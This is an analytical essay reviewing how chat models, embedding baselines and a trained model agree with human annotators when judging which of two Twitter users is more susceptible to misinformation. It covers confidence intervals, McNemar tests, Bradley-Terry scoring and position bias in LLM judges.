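One of the published examples suggests that topic affects the trained model's scores too. The user had retweeted an estimate that 24 US states still had uncontrolled spread of the virus, along with several news reports about outbreaks. The model scored this user 38.62 for a tweet warning that infection rates were too high and that a second wave would come. The average overall score among US users in Liu and colleagues' larger sample was −2.87.

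The warning was a randomly chosen tweet about COVID-19 and isn't clearly misinformation. Liu and colleagues think this suggests that their model can also estimate susceptibility to accurate posts. A simpler explanation is that the score largely reflects how likely someone is to repost a tweet, and this user would plausibly have reposted the warning. One example can't show whether the same user would also get high scores for false tweets. If that happened often, people who share a lot of accurate health news would look susceptible, just as the debunker does under the cosine baseline.

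### What each method had to work with

The three methods did not receive the same information.

| | Chat model | Cosine baseline | Trained susceptibility model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by each user | Five tweets | Number not stated | Number not stated |
| Definition of susceptibility | Yes | No | No |
| Known misinformation tweets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Records of who reposted what | No | No | Yes, about 6,100 training pairs |

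The two embedding methods are the easiest to compare because they used the same encoder and the same collection of misinformation. If they were also given the same posts, they differ mainly in the training on reposts, and the gap of about nine percentage points in their agreement with the annotators is an estimate of how much that training helped.

The chat model had a written definition of susceptibility, which the embedding methods lacked, and could draw on whatever it had learned about the pandemic from its training data. But it had no list of false claims to compare the tweets with, and no examples of people who had shared such claims. Its lower score could reflect poor judgement, missing information or both. Liu and colleagues describe their method as outperforming ChatGPT. This is true of the systems as they set them up, but their model, unlike the chat model, was trained on thousands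 of examples of a closely related task.

It is also unclear whether the embedding methods used the same five tweets as the annotators and the chat model. In training, a user's vector came from up to ten days of posts. If Liu and colleagues did the same for the comparison, the embedding methods may have had far more text. More text should give a better picture of the user, but it would not necessarily improve agreement with the annotators. If the five tweets they judged were unusual for the user, a method that used all the posts could give the right answer about that user and still not match the annotators' choice.

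Two changes would make the comparison fairer. Running the encoder on only the five tweets would give all the methods the same evidence about each user. Adding either some known misinformation tweets or a few example users labelled as reposters and non-reposters to the chat model's prompt would show how much of the model's disadvantage came from missing information.

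## What the agreement figures show

Besides having unequal inputs, the comparison rests on only 107 user pairs, so percentages to two decimal places look more precise than they are. The trained susceptibility model agreed with the human annotators on 78 pairs (72.90%), the cosine baseline on 68 (63.55%), and the chat model on 67 (62.62%). The chat model was therefore one pair behind the cosine baseline and eleven behind the trained model.

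### A lead of one pair

In an appendix to the final version of their paper, Liu and colleagues explain why they compared their model with only two other methods, and say that cosine similarity "is not a weak baseline" and performs even better than ChatGPT. It is reasonable to say the baseline is not weak, since it matched the annotators on 68 pairs, well above the 53 or 54 that guessing would produce on average. It also matched them more often than ChatGPT did, but by only one pair.

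The first version of the paper, *From Scroll to Misbelief*, appeared in November 2023 and had the two methods in the opposite order.

| | First version | Final version | Pairs out of 107 | 95% interval for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained susceptibility model | 73.06 ± 8.19 | 72.90 | 78 | 64% to 80% |
| Cosine baseline | 63.00 ± 9.07 | 63.55 | 68 | 54% to 72% |
| Chat model | 64.85 ± 9.02 | 62.62 | 67 | 53% to 71% |

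The first version's scores don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs. For example, 64.85% of 107 is 69.4. The scores are probably averages from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 107 pairs at random from the original 107, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score each time. The average of these recalculated scores is close to the original score, and their spread shows how uncertain the original is. The ± figures fit this explanation, since they are close to the 95% margins expected with 107 pairs.

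Between the two versions, the trained model's score changed by 0.16 percentage points and the cosine baseline's by 0.55. Averaging over a limited number of resamples could explain both changes. The chat model's score fell by 2.23 points, equivalent to more than two pairs, so some of its answers probably changed, perhaps because Liu and colleagues reran it or used a different version. A change in two or three answers was enough to reverse the order, so these results give no good reason to prefer either method.

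### How uncertain each score is

A different random sample of 107 pairs would have given somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this effect could be. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true agreement rate, meaning the rate over all the pairs they could have sampled. The Wilson interval works well for percentages from small samples:

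(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the chat model, p is 0.626 and n is 107, so the formula gives (0.644 ± 0.093) / 1.036, or about 53% to 71%.

All three intervals lie above 50%, so all three methods did better than guessing. Coin tosses would match 67 or more of the gold labels only about 0.6% of the time, so the chat model picked up something relevant from the tweets. It is less clear how much, because a true rate of 53% would make it almost useless, while 71% would put it close to the trained model's observed score.

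These intervals understate the full uncertainty because they account only for the sampling of pairs, not for variation from rerunning the chat model, rewording its prompt or using other annotators.

### Comparing two methods on the same pairs

The intervals of the trained model and the chat model overlap, but this doesn't settle whether one is better. Both methods judged the same pairs, so an unusually hard sample would lower both scores without necessarily changing the gap between them. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the pairs that exactly one method judged correctly.

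Let b be the number of pairs that only the first method gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the methods are equally good, each of these pairs is like a coin toss, so b and c should be similar. The test measures how far apart they are:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The p-value is the probability of getting a z at least this far from zero if the methods are equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

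The trained model disagreed with the gold label on 29 pairs and the chat model on 40, so b − c is 11. The sum b + c depends on how many pairs both models got wrong, which Liu and colleagues don't report. If the models' errors were independent, the chat model would also be wrong on about 37% of the trained model's 29 errors, or 11 pairs. The trained model alone would then be right on 29 pairs (b) and the chat model alone on 18 (c), which gives z = 11/√47 = 1.60 and a p-value of about 0.11.

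| Both wrong | Only the trained model right | Only the chat model right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 29 | 0.19 |
| 11 (independent errors) | 29 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 19 | 21 | 10 | 0.048 |
| 29 | 11 | 0 | 0.001 |

The p-value falls below 0.05 only if the chat model was wrong on at least 19 of the 29 pairs that the trained model got wrong. That would be an error rate of 66% on those pairs, compared with 37% overall. An exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, requires 22 shared errors.

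Some overlap is likely because some pairs are hard for any method, but this alone probably wouldn't produce 19 shared errors. If both methods guessed on the roughly 21 pairs that split the annotators and made independent errors on the rest, they would share about 12 errors, only one more than if all their errors were independent. To share 19, they would need another common source of error, such as certain kinds of tweet. That is possible, but nobody has published evidence for it.

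Whether the trained model's ten-pair lead over the cosine baseline is statistically significant also depends on how many errors the two share. The p-value is about 0.14 if their errors are independent and below 0.05 if they share at least 21. A large overlap is more plausible here, because both methods use the same encoder and the same misinformation tweets. The trained model is still the best guess for the most accurate of the three, but the published figures don't establish this.

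The cosine baseline leads the chat model by one pair, and the exact test gives a p-value of 1 for that difference however much the two methods' errors overlap. The methods may still differ in quality. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 12-point advantage for the chat model to a 14-point advantage for the baseline.

### The first version's p-value

*From Scroll to Misbelief* reports a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the trained model's lead over the cosine baseline. A lead of about ten points on 107 pairs can't produce a p-value that small.

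A ten-pair lead gives the smallest possible p-value when the cosine baseline is never right on a pair that the trained model gets wrong. The trained model is then right on all ten pairs that only one of the two gets right. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin lands on the same side ten times in a row, which is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. For an 11-pair lead, it is about 0.001. For a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, there would have to be about 49 such pairs, with the trained model right on all of them.

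The most likely explanation is that the calculation treated bootstrap resamples as independent data. Every resample reuses the same 107 pairs, so drawing more resamples adds no information about the methods. But an ordinary t-test, which compares two averages, would count each resampled score as a new observation, so the p-value would shrink as the number of resamples grew. If the ± figures are 95% margins, about 40 resampled scores per method would be enough to produce a p-value this small.

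A correct bootstrap scores both methods on the same drawn pairs in each resample and records which one is ahead. If the two methods' errors were independent, the cosine baseline would be level or ahead in about 8% of resamples. This is consistent with McNemar's test and far larger than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The final version omits both the p-value and the ± margins for the agreement scores. Removing the p-value was an improvement, but the margins were useful because without them readers can easily mistake a one-pair lead for a real difference.

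### How many pairs a clear answer would need

The number of pairs needed depends mainly on the size of the gap. For an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05, the approximate number is:

n = 7.85 × d / g²

Here g is the true gap between the two methods, and d is the share of pairs on which exactly one of them is right. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detecting the gap.

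If two methods score about 73% and 63% and their errors are independent, d, the share of pairs on which exactly one of them is right, is about 0.44. Detecting the ten-point gap then takes about 345 pairs. If the errors overlap enough to reduce d to 0.25, about 200 pairs are enough. Detecting a one-point gap takes between 20,000 and 37,000 pairs, because a gap one tenth the size needs about a hundred times as many.

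With 107 pairs, a study can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 14 to 18 points. The study had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true ten-point advantage for the trained model if the models' errors were independent, and a slightly better than one-in-two chance if their errors overlapped by the larger amount. The lack of a clearly significant result is therefore weak evidence against the trained model.

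A larger study would have been affordable. If the $0.50 that Liu and colleagues paid was for one judgement, three judgements on each of 345 pairs would have cost about $520 before fees. Detecting a one-point difference between the cosine baseline and the chat model could cost over $55,000, and a difference that small would hardly matter in practice. Testing several chat models and prompts on a few hundred pairs would be more useful.

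### How far the methods were from human agreement

The earlier estimate of the human ceiling, 87% to 92%, corresponds to 93 to 98 of the 107 pairs. The upper ends of the three methods' intervals are 80%, 72% and 71%, all below that range. The estimate depends on assumptions about how Liu and colleagues calculated kappa, but it would have to be much too high to change this result.

Guessing already gives 50% agreement, so we can compare the methods by how much of the distance from 50% to the ceiling they covered. The trained model covered 55% to 62% of it, the cosine baseline 32% to 37%, and the chat model 30% to 34%.

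The replacement test by Omar and colleagues, which by default allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%, is another way to judge the shortfall. Nobody has published its result for these pairs. A rough estimate assumes that two annotators choose the same user in 87% of pairs, and that the chat model matches an individual annotator about as often as it matches the gold label. Replacing one annotator with the chat model would then lower chance-corrected agreement from 0.74 to about 0.41. Disagreement, which is 1 minus that number, would rise from 0.26 to about 0.59 with the chat model and about 0.45 with the trained model, so both would fail the test by a wide margin.

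Chat models have agreed much more closely with human raters on some other tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge and human raters agreed in 86.7% of comparisons on whether a response broke a rule. Their kappa was 0.71, close to the 0.76 among the human raters. On the susceptibility task, the annotators' kappa was similar, at 0.74, but the chat model's kappa with the gold label was only about 0.25, assuming that A and B were each the correct answer about half the time.

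*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that measured how often an LLM judge agreed with human experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The chat model's 62.62% is below this range, although its interval extends to 71%. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and some may have more than two possible answers, which makes agreement by chance less likely. The chat model also had to infer a hidden trait, and its agreement might have been lowered by position bias, a tendency to favour one user because of where their tweets appear in the prompt.

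### No published rerun with a newer model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the user-pair task with a newer chat model, so the 62.62% is the only known result for a chat model on this exact task. It came from gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which is far less capable than today's models.

The closest recent studies have chat models simulate people's responses to misinformation rather than compare two users. Choi and colleagues gave models the profiles of survey participants and had the models predict their answers. The predictions correlated moderately with the real answers and only partly reproduced their distribution. *Belief-Sim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) simulated the susceptibility of demographic groups and reached up to 92% alignment when the models had information about each group's beliefs. This is encouraging, but a model that predicts a group well can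 still be poor at telling two of its members apart. Neither study's results can be converted into an agreement score for user pairs.

A current model would probably do better than 62.62%, but how much better is hard to predict. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that the dataset mattered more than the choice of model or prompt. With the best of several prompting methods for each dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed their replacement test on 16 of the 20. But on the Loneliness dataset, no model passed with the standard prompt, and replacing one of three human answers with the best model's answer lowered agreement from 0.90 to 0.61. The annotators' fairly high agreement on susceptibility therefore doesn't guarantee that a newer model would match them.

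A rerun would take little compute for anyone who has the 107 pairs, since each prompt contains only ten tweets and some instructions. If a new model matched the gold label on 90 pairs, the 95% interval for its agreement rate would be about 76% to 90%. That would be a clear improvement over the old chat model, but it would not show whether the new one had reached the human ceiling.

### What to report alongside an agreement score

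*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises LLM-as-a-judge studies for typically publishing a single figure with no confidence interval. In the susceptibility study, replacing "62.62%" with "67 of 107 pairs, 95% interval 53% to 71%" would take up little more space and give readers the sample size and the uncertainty.

Researchers should also state which sources of uncertainty an interval covers, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends. An interval might reflect the choice of test items, repeated runs of the judge, or both. When comparing two systems on the same items, researchers should keep each item's results together during resampling, for the same reason that McNemar's test uses the pairs on which the methods differ. Publishing the four counts for each comparison (both right, only the first right, only the second right,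 both wrong) would let anyone run that test.

Fiedler also warns about near-ties. In one test, a judge graded two language models' answers to maths questions. The models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the judge's raw verdicts put the better model 4.6 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The interval accounted for random variation but not for the judge's tendency to make more mistakes with one model's answers than with the other's. A small lead can therefore be misleading even when it is statistically significant, and the cosine baseline's one-pair lead was not significant.

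A non-significant result can also mislead, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether a judge was systematically stricter or more lenient than human raters, and finds no significant difference in 14 of 15 comparisons. For one system, it concludes that the judge and the humans were statistically equivalent, which the test can't establish. The average raw agreement of 95% is better evidence that the judge worked well. To show that a judge is good enough, researchers need to decide in advance how large a shortfall they would accept and test whether the true shortfall is smaller, as Omar and colleagues do.

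Calderon and colleagues point out that there is no established threshold for how high a measure such as accuracy must be before a judge can replace a human. Researchers should therefore report human agreement in the same units as the judge's score. Liu and colleagues report a kappa for the annotators but percentages for the three methods, so readers have to convert one into the other to see how large the gap is.

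## Comparing pairs or scoring people one at a time

Comparing two people avoids the problem that some human raters score more strictly than others. A chat model that rates every user with the same prompt is in effect a single rater, so this advantage may not carry over. Researchers have tested this on political texts, exam questions and software tasks, with mixed results.

### From comparisons to scores

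To turn many comparisons into one score per person, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each person a positive number s, called a strength, and assumes:

probability that the judge picks i over j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose a judge compares Ann with Ben 15 times, with different tweets each time, and picks Ann as the more susceptible 10 times. The judge also compares Ben with a third user, Cara, 15 times and picks Ben 10 times. Strengths of 4 for Ann, 2 for Ben and 1 for Cara reproduce both results, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two thirds. The model also predicts that the judge would pick Ann over Cara 80% of the time, although the judge never compared them. Counting wins would put Ben first, with 15 to Ann's 10, because he was in twice as many comparisons.

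Now suppose the judge also compares Ann with Cara 15 times and picks Ann only 9 times. No strengths fit all three results exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the results most probable. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals this way, starts with equal strengths and adjusts them repeatedly until they stop changing. In this example, the strengths settle at about 2.08 for Ann, 1.44 for Ben and 1 for Cara.

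| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picked over Ben | 67% | 59% |
| Ben picked over Cara | 67% | 59% |
| Ann picked over Cara | 60% | 68% |

These scores are still relative, because only the ratios between strengths matter. The model also assumes that one number per person can explain every comparison. The imperfect fit here could be due to chance, or to the judge comparing some pairs mainly on belief and others mainly on sharing. A judge that favours whichever user comes first can also distort the scores, a problem *Who can we trust?* (2026) discusses.

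The 107 pairs in the susceptibility study can't produce such scores. Liu and colleagues drew the pairs at random from thousands of users, so nearly every user must have appeared only once, and no chain of comparisons links most of the users. A common scale wouldn't require comparing every possible pair; *Introspective X Training* (2026) found that seven comparisons per document were enough for a stable ranking of training texts. But even at ten comparisons per user, ranking the 100,000 Twitter users that Liu and colleagues scored would take 500,000 prompts, compared with 100,000 for rating each user once.

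### Why plain ratings bunch together

Rating people one at a time costs less than comparing pairs, but language models tend to use only a few of the available numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), ratings from 0 to 10 clustered between 5 and 7 unless the prompt discouraged it.

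A likely cause is that models tend to output numbers that were common in their training data. Licht and colleagues note that "25 percent" appears about five million times in one large training collection, but "24 percent" only about one million times.

When a model's ratings bunch together, some users tie, and a tie doesn't show which of two users is more susceptible. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models rate both chatbot answers in each pair from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave both answers the same rating in 17% of pairs, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 35%. A scale from 1 to 99 reduced the smaller model's ties to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%.

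Much of the missing detail is still available inside the model. Before producing a rating, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. Normally only the chosen number is visible, but researchers can use the probabilities to calculate an average:

weighted rating = Σ k × P(k) / Σ P(k)

Here k runs over the allowed ratings, and P(k) is the model's probability for each. Suppose a model's most likely rating is 6 for both Ann and Ben, with a probability of 60%. For Ann, it gives 30% to a 7 and 10% to a 5, so her weighted rating is 6.2. For Ben, it gives 30% to a 5 and 10% to a 4, so his is 5.5. Ann's weighted rating is higher even though their plain ratings are tied.

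These small differences are informative. When GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied, the weighted ratings were 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues found the average more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test data.

Weighting does little to separate scores when a model is nearly certain of its first choice. If a model gave both Ann and Ben a 99% probability of a 6, their weighted averages would hardly differ. This happened with Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores for the advertisements stayed bunched together even after weighting. Asking a model to explain itself before rating can also make weighting less useful, because it tends to concentrate the probabilities on fewer numbers.

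Researchers also need access to the probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens. That list was typically missing at least one of the nine ratings for more than 90% of texts.

### Pairs against weighted ratings

Licht and colleagues compared plain ratings, pairwise comparisons combined with the Bradley-Terry model, weighted ratings, and small models trained on human comparisons. They used three collections of US political texts that human raters had already compared in pairs.

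| Dataset | Texts | Human-compared pairs | What the raters compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration fear | 334 survey answers | 6,489 | Fear or worry about immigration |
| Ad negativity | 935 advertisements from the 2008 Senate elections | 9,489 | Negativity towards candidates |
| Grandstanding | 3,499 statements from House committee hearings | 38,348 | Opinion and posturing, as opposed to facts and requests for information |

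They prompted five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. For pairwise comparisons, they varied the order and labels of the two texts and averaged the results. They tested every method on 100 texts per dataset and measured accuracy and rank correlation. Accuracy is the share of human comparisons that a method reproduces. Rank correlation measures how closely a method's ordering matches the one derived from all the human comparisons, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

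Pairwise comparisons beat plain ratings, but weighted ratings roughly matched or beat pairwise comparisons. The results for Qwen 2.5 32B are typical of the larger models. Each cell gives accuracy followed by rank correlation.

| Qwen 2.5 32B | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, no examples | 71%, 0.68 | 80%, 0.85 | 66%, 0.51 |
| Weighted ratings, no examples | 72%, 0.71 | 79%, 0.87 | 65%, 0.58 |
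| Pairs, five examples | 77%, 0.85 | 80%, 0.85 | 68%, 0.59 |
| Weighted ratings, five examples | 77%, 0.85 | 80%, 0.90 | 66%, 0.61 |

The accuracies of the two formats never differ by more than two percentage points here. Adding five examples made a much bigger difference on the immigration texts, raising the rank correlation from 0.68 to 0.85 for pairs and from 0.71 to 0.85 for ratings. The chat model in the susceptibility study was given no examples, so adding some might have helped it more than changing the format.

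Comparing pairs worked worst for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without examples, its rank correlation on grandstanding was only 0.21 with pairs, but 0.57 with weighted ratings. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for chatbot answers. GPT-4o did better with pairs, while smaller models often did better with ratings. They suggest that comparing takes a more capable model because it has to use two texts at once.

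Pairs did have one advantage, which was a smaller error on the immigration texts. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B's typical error was 0.18 with pairs and 0.30 with weighted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs may therefore be better for estimating how far apart two texts are, but this doesn't matter for naming the more susceptible of two users, which depends only on their order.

Grandstanding was the hardest quality to judge. No prompted model exceeded 69% accuracy, and the best rank correlation was 0.66. Accuracy can be low even when the overall ranking is reasonable, because accuracy counts every close call, while the human ranking combines about 20 comparisons per text. The chat model's 62.62% accuracy on susceptibility is only slightly below this range. However, close calls are a less convincing explanation for that result, since the annotators mostly agreed with each other on susceptibility.

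Some of the models' apparent errors were probably mistakes in the human data. Licht and colleagues selected 60 pairs of immigration texts where a model's weighted ratings strongly disagreed with the human-based scores. Four people, two of them from the research team, judged these pairs without knowing which method had produced which order. A majority agreed with the model on 41 pairs and with the earlier human scores on one, and there was no clear winner on the other 18. The sample is small and deliberately extreme, but it shows that scores built from thousands of human comparisons can still be wrong about individual texts.

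### Training a small model on human comparisons

Researchers who have human comparisons can also use them to fine-tune a small language model, meaning to continue its training on a specific task. The model gives each text a score r, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_higher − r_lower)

Here r_higher is the score of the text that the human rater picked, r_lower is the score of the other text, and σ is the sigmoid function. If the model scores the picked text 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two scores towards the human order. After training, the model can score texts one at a time, so human raters keep the benefits of comparing texts but the model doesn't have to compare them.

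Licht and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than most of the models they prompted, on 2,000 pairs from each dataset. It reached rank correlations of 0.89 on immigration fear, 0.89 on ad negativity and 0.73 on grandstanding. The best prompted results were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66. Its accuracies of 77%, 80% and 66% were also close to the best, but they are slightly inflated because most test pairs included one text from the training set.

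The choice of small model and the type of training data both matter. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.60 on grandstanding with the same number of pairs. DeBERTa needed more data to do well when Licht and colleagues trained it directly on scores derived from the comparisons.

The trained susceptibility model learned from records of reposts, so nobody has shown what a model trained on human comparisons of users could do. The 107 labelled pairs are too few to find out. At $0.50 each, 2,000 single judgements would cost about $1,000 before fees. More might be necessary, since susceptibility often isn't visible in a text, whereas fear of immigration usually is.

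### Exam questions and software tasks

In *Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension* (Raina and Gales, 2024), an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, ranked 658 English reading questions by difficulty much more accurately when it compared pairs than when it rated questions one at a time. The rank correlation with true difficulty, based on test-takers' results, was 0.404 when the model compared each question with 250 others and 0.183 when it rated each from 1 to 10. A classifier trained on about 100,000 questions labelled by school level reached 0.387.

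Bunching doesn't easily explain this gap. Raina and Gales averaged 250 ratings per question, which should have much the same effect as weighting by probability, unless the model gave nearly the same answer every time. The susceptibility study also used a GPT-3.5 model without examples, so this result suggests that asking for ratings would not necessarily have improved on 62.62%. But the 0.404 came from 250 comparisons per question, whereas the chat model's choice between two users presumably came from one or two prompts.

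Newer models also tend to rank exam questions better by comparing pairs. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tested six open models on questions from two US medical licensing exams. Comparing pairs gave a higher rank correlation than single, unweighted ratings from 0 to 100 in 11 of 12 cases. The best model scored 0.424 with pairs and 0.349 with ratings on one exam, and 0.439 and 0.411 on the other. The study doesn't show whether comparing pairs would also beat weighted ratings.

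Most models got about 95% of the benefit of 40 comparisons per question from the first 10 to 15. The weakest judge on the first exam improved only from 0.158 with five comparisons to 0.174 with 40, because repetition doesn't correct poor judgements. Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, reached 0.443 and 0.488 on the test questions with a single plain rating each, about as good as the best combinations of pairwise judgements and other signals from the open models. A more capable model can therefore make up for a less favourable format.

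Software tasks gave the opposite result. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on story points, the units software teams use to estimate a task's effort. The models either estimated each task separately or chose the larger of two tasks. For all four models, ordering tasks by their separate estimates was more accurate than choosing between them, on average over 16 projects.

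| Model | Direct comparison | Order implied by separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 58.2% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.6% | 58.7% |

The size of DeepSeek's advantage is doubtful. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.39 with the true story points, which would normally mean about 63% of pairs were in the right order. Shetty and colleagues' formula counts tied estimates as errors, which should have lowered the accuracy further. If they left out ties instead, the separate estimates were scored on an easier set of pairs than the direct comparisons.

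Comparing pairs is therefore a reasonable choice for a chat model, especially when token probabilities are unavailable, but it isn't reliably better than scoring people one at a time. Which format works better depends on the model, the task and the kind of rating. None of these studies had a model judge a person's susceptibility, so only a test on user pairs could show which works better for that task.

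### Recalling a reputation or judging a stranger

Some of the most impressive results with pairwise comparison concern well-known people. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 compare all 5,151 pairs of 102 US senators. They gave it only each senator's name, party and state, and asked which was more liberal or more conservative. Bradley-Terry scores from the answers correlated at 0.967 with a standard measure based on senators' votes.

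Much of that figure reflects the difference between the parties, since scores based only on party would also give a high overall correlation. The correlation was 0.838 among Democrats alone and 0.649 among Republicans alone, so the model's scores also captured differences between senators in the same party. Similar scores for support of gun control helped predict which Republican senators would vote for a 2022 gun safety law, although the model's training data ended in 2021.

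A later study, *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025), asked three open models which of two US federal agencies people perceive as more liberal, covering 123 agencies in all. The resulting scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives.

Both studies draw on what models have learned from news reports, speeches and commentary. Recalling what people have written about an agency suits the agency study, which aims to measure reputation. An ordinary Twitter user usually has no such public record. The chat model may have learned that gargling salt water doesn't kill the coronavirus, but it has to infer from five tweets whether the user believes it does.

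Wu acknowledges this limit, warning that models may misjudge agencies that rarely appear in their training data. Wu and colleagues suggest comparing texts, such as campaign material or tweets, when a model may not know enough about a politician.

Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts*, scored 500 political tweets by comparing them in pairs. GPT-3.5 judged which tweet in each pair was more hostile towards Republicans and, separately, towards Democrats, with 20 sampled comparisons per tweet. The human labels had never been put online, so the model could not have memorised them. The scores had rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.56 with the number of human coders who saw hostility in a tweet. When the model first summarised each tweet and identified its target and tone, the correlations rose to 0.64 and 0.61.

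Judging susceptibility from tweets is harder still, because five tweets may contain no sign of how susceptible their author is, whereas a reader can point to the words that make a tweet hostile. The chat model's 62.62% agreement on user pairs corresponds very roughly to a rank correlation of 0.37, well below the figures for hostility. The tasks and human labels differ too much to attribute the whole gap to missing evidence about the author.

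An experiment with senators could separate recall from inference more clearly. A model would compare the same senators twice, first by name and then from five tweets each, with names and other identifying details removed. The drop in correlation would show how much of the original result depended on knowing who the senators were.

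## Position bias and other errors of a comparing judge

A chat model's choice between Ann and Ben may depend on whose tweets come first in the prompt. Liu and colleagues don't report asking about each pair in both orders, so we can't tell how much this position bias affected their study. Research on other tasks suggests how large the bias is likely to be, and what other errors arise when a model compares two texts or two people.

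### The swap test

A swap test presents each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a judge comparing Ann and Ben answers "A" when Ann is User A and "B" when she is User B, it has picked Ann both times. If it answers "A" both times, it has picked Ann once and Ben once, so its verdict depends on position. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's pick changes in this way. When the pick changes, one of the two answers must be wrong, so the test works without gold labels. But a judge can pass the test and still be inaccurate, because it can pick the wrong user both times.

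Flips can result from chance as well as position bias. A judge that tossed a coin each time would flip on half the pairs, but it would choose the first slot both times about as often as it chose the second slot both times. Position bias makes one of these outcomes much more common.

Finer answers let the test separate the two influences within a single pair. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts verdicts into numbers from 2 (first item much better) to −2 (second item much better). Swapping the items reverses the sign of a preference for the item but not of a preference for the slot. Suppose the chat model could have used the annotators' four answers, with "Definitely User A" worth 2 and "Probably User A" worth 1. It answers "Definitely User A" when Ann is User A and "Probably User A" when Ben is. Half the difference, (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, is its preference for Ann, and half the sum, (2 +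 1)/2 = 1.5, is its preference for the first slot. With single-letter answers, the pair would count as a flip, and the slight preference for Ann would not show. The calculation assumes that the numbers reflect the real distances between the answers.

### What position bias does to agreement

Suppose a judge goes by position on a share q of pairs and matches the gold label at rate a on the rest. If the order of the two users is random, then:

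agreement = (1 − q)a + 0.5q

A choice by position is right half the time. If a judge decides 45% of pairs by position (q = 0.45) and is right on 73% of the rest (a = 0.73), its overall agreement is 0.55 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.45, or about 63%. A judge could therefore match the trained susceptibility model on the pairs it decides by content and still score about the same as the chat model overall. These values are illustrative, not a finding about the 2023 test.

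The formula also shows how much position bias would explain the chat model's whole shortfall. If a judge scored 87%, the lower estimate of the human ceiling, on pairs it judged by content, it would have to choose by position on 66% of all pairs to score 62.62% overall.

### How often verdicts flip, and in which direction

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four chat models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. The judges changed their pick when the order was swapped in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of advertising in chatbot answers, allowed ties, but its eight judges still gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap in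 31.4% of cases on average. The most consistent judge did so in 24.4%.

These rates are well below 66%, so position bias probably doesn't explain all of the chat model's shortfall. But weak judges can have much higher flip rates. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found a flip rate of 78% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, when it compared school texts.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A on 21 questions. Yagubyan describes answer A as the one presented first. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2.4% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A on 17 questions, a split that could easily occur by chance.

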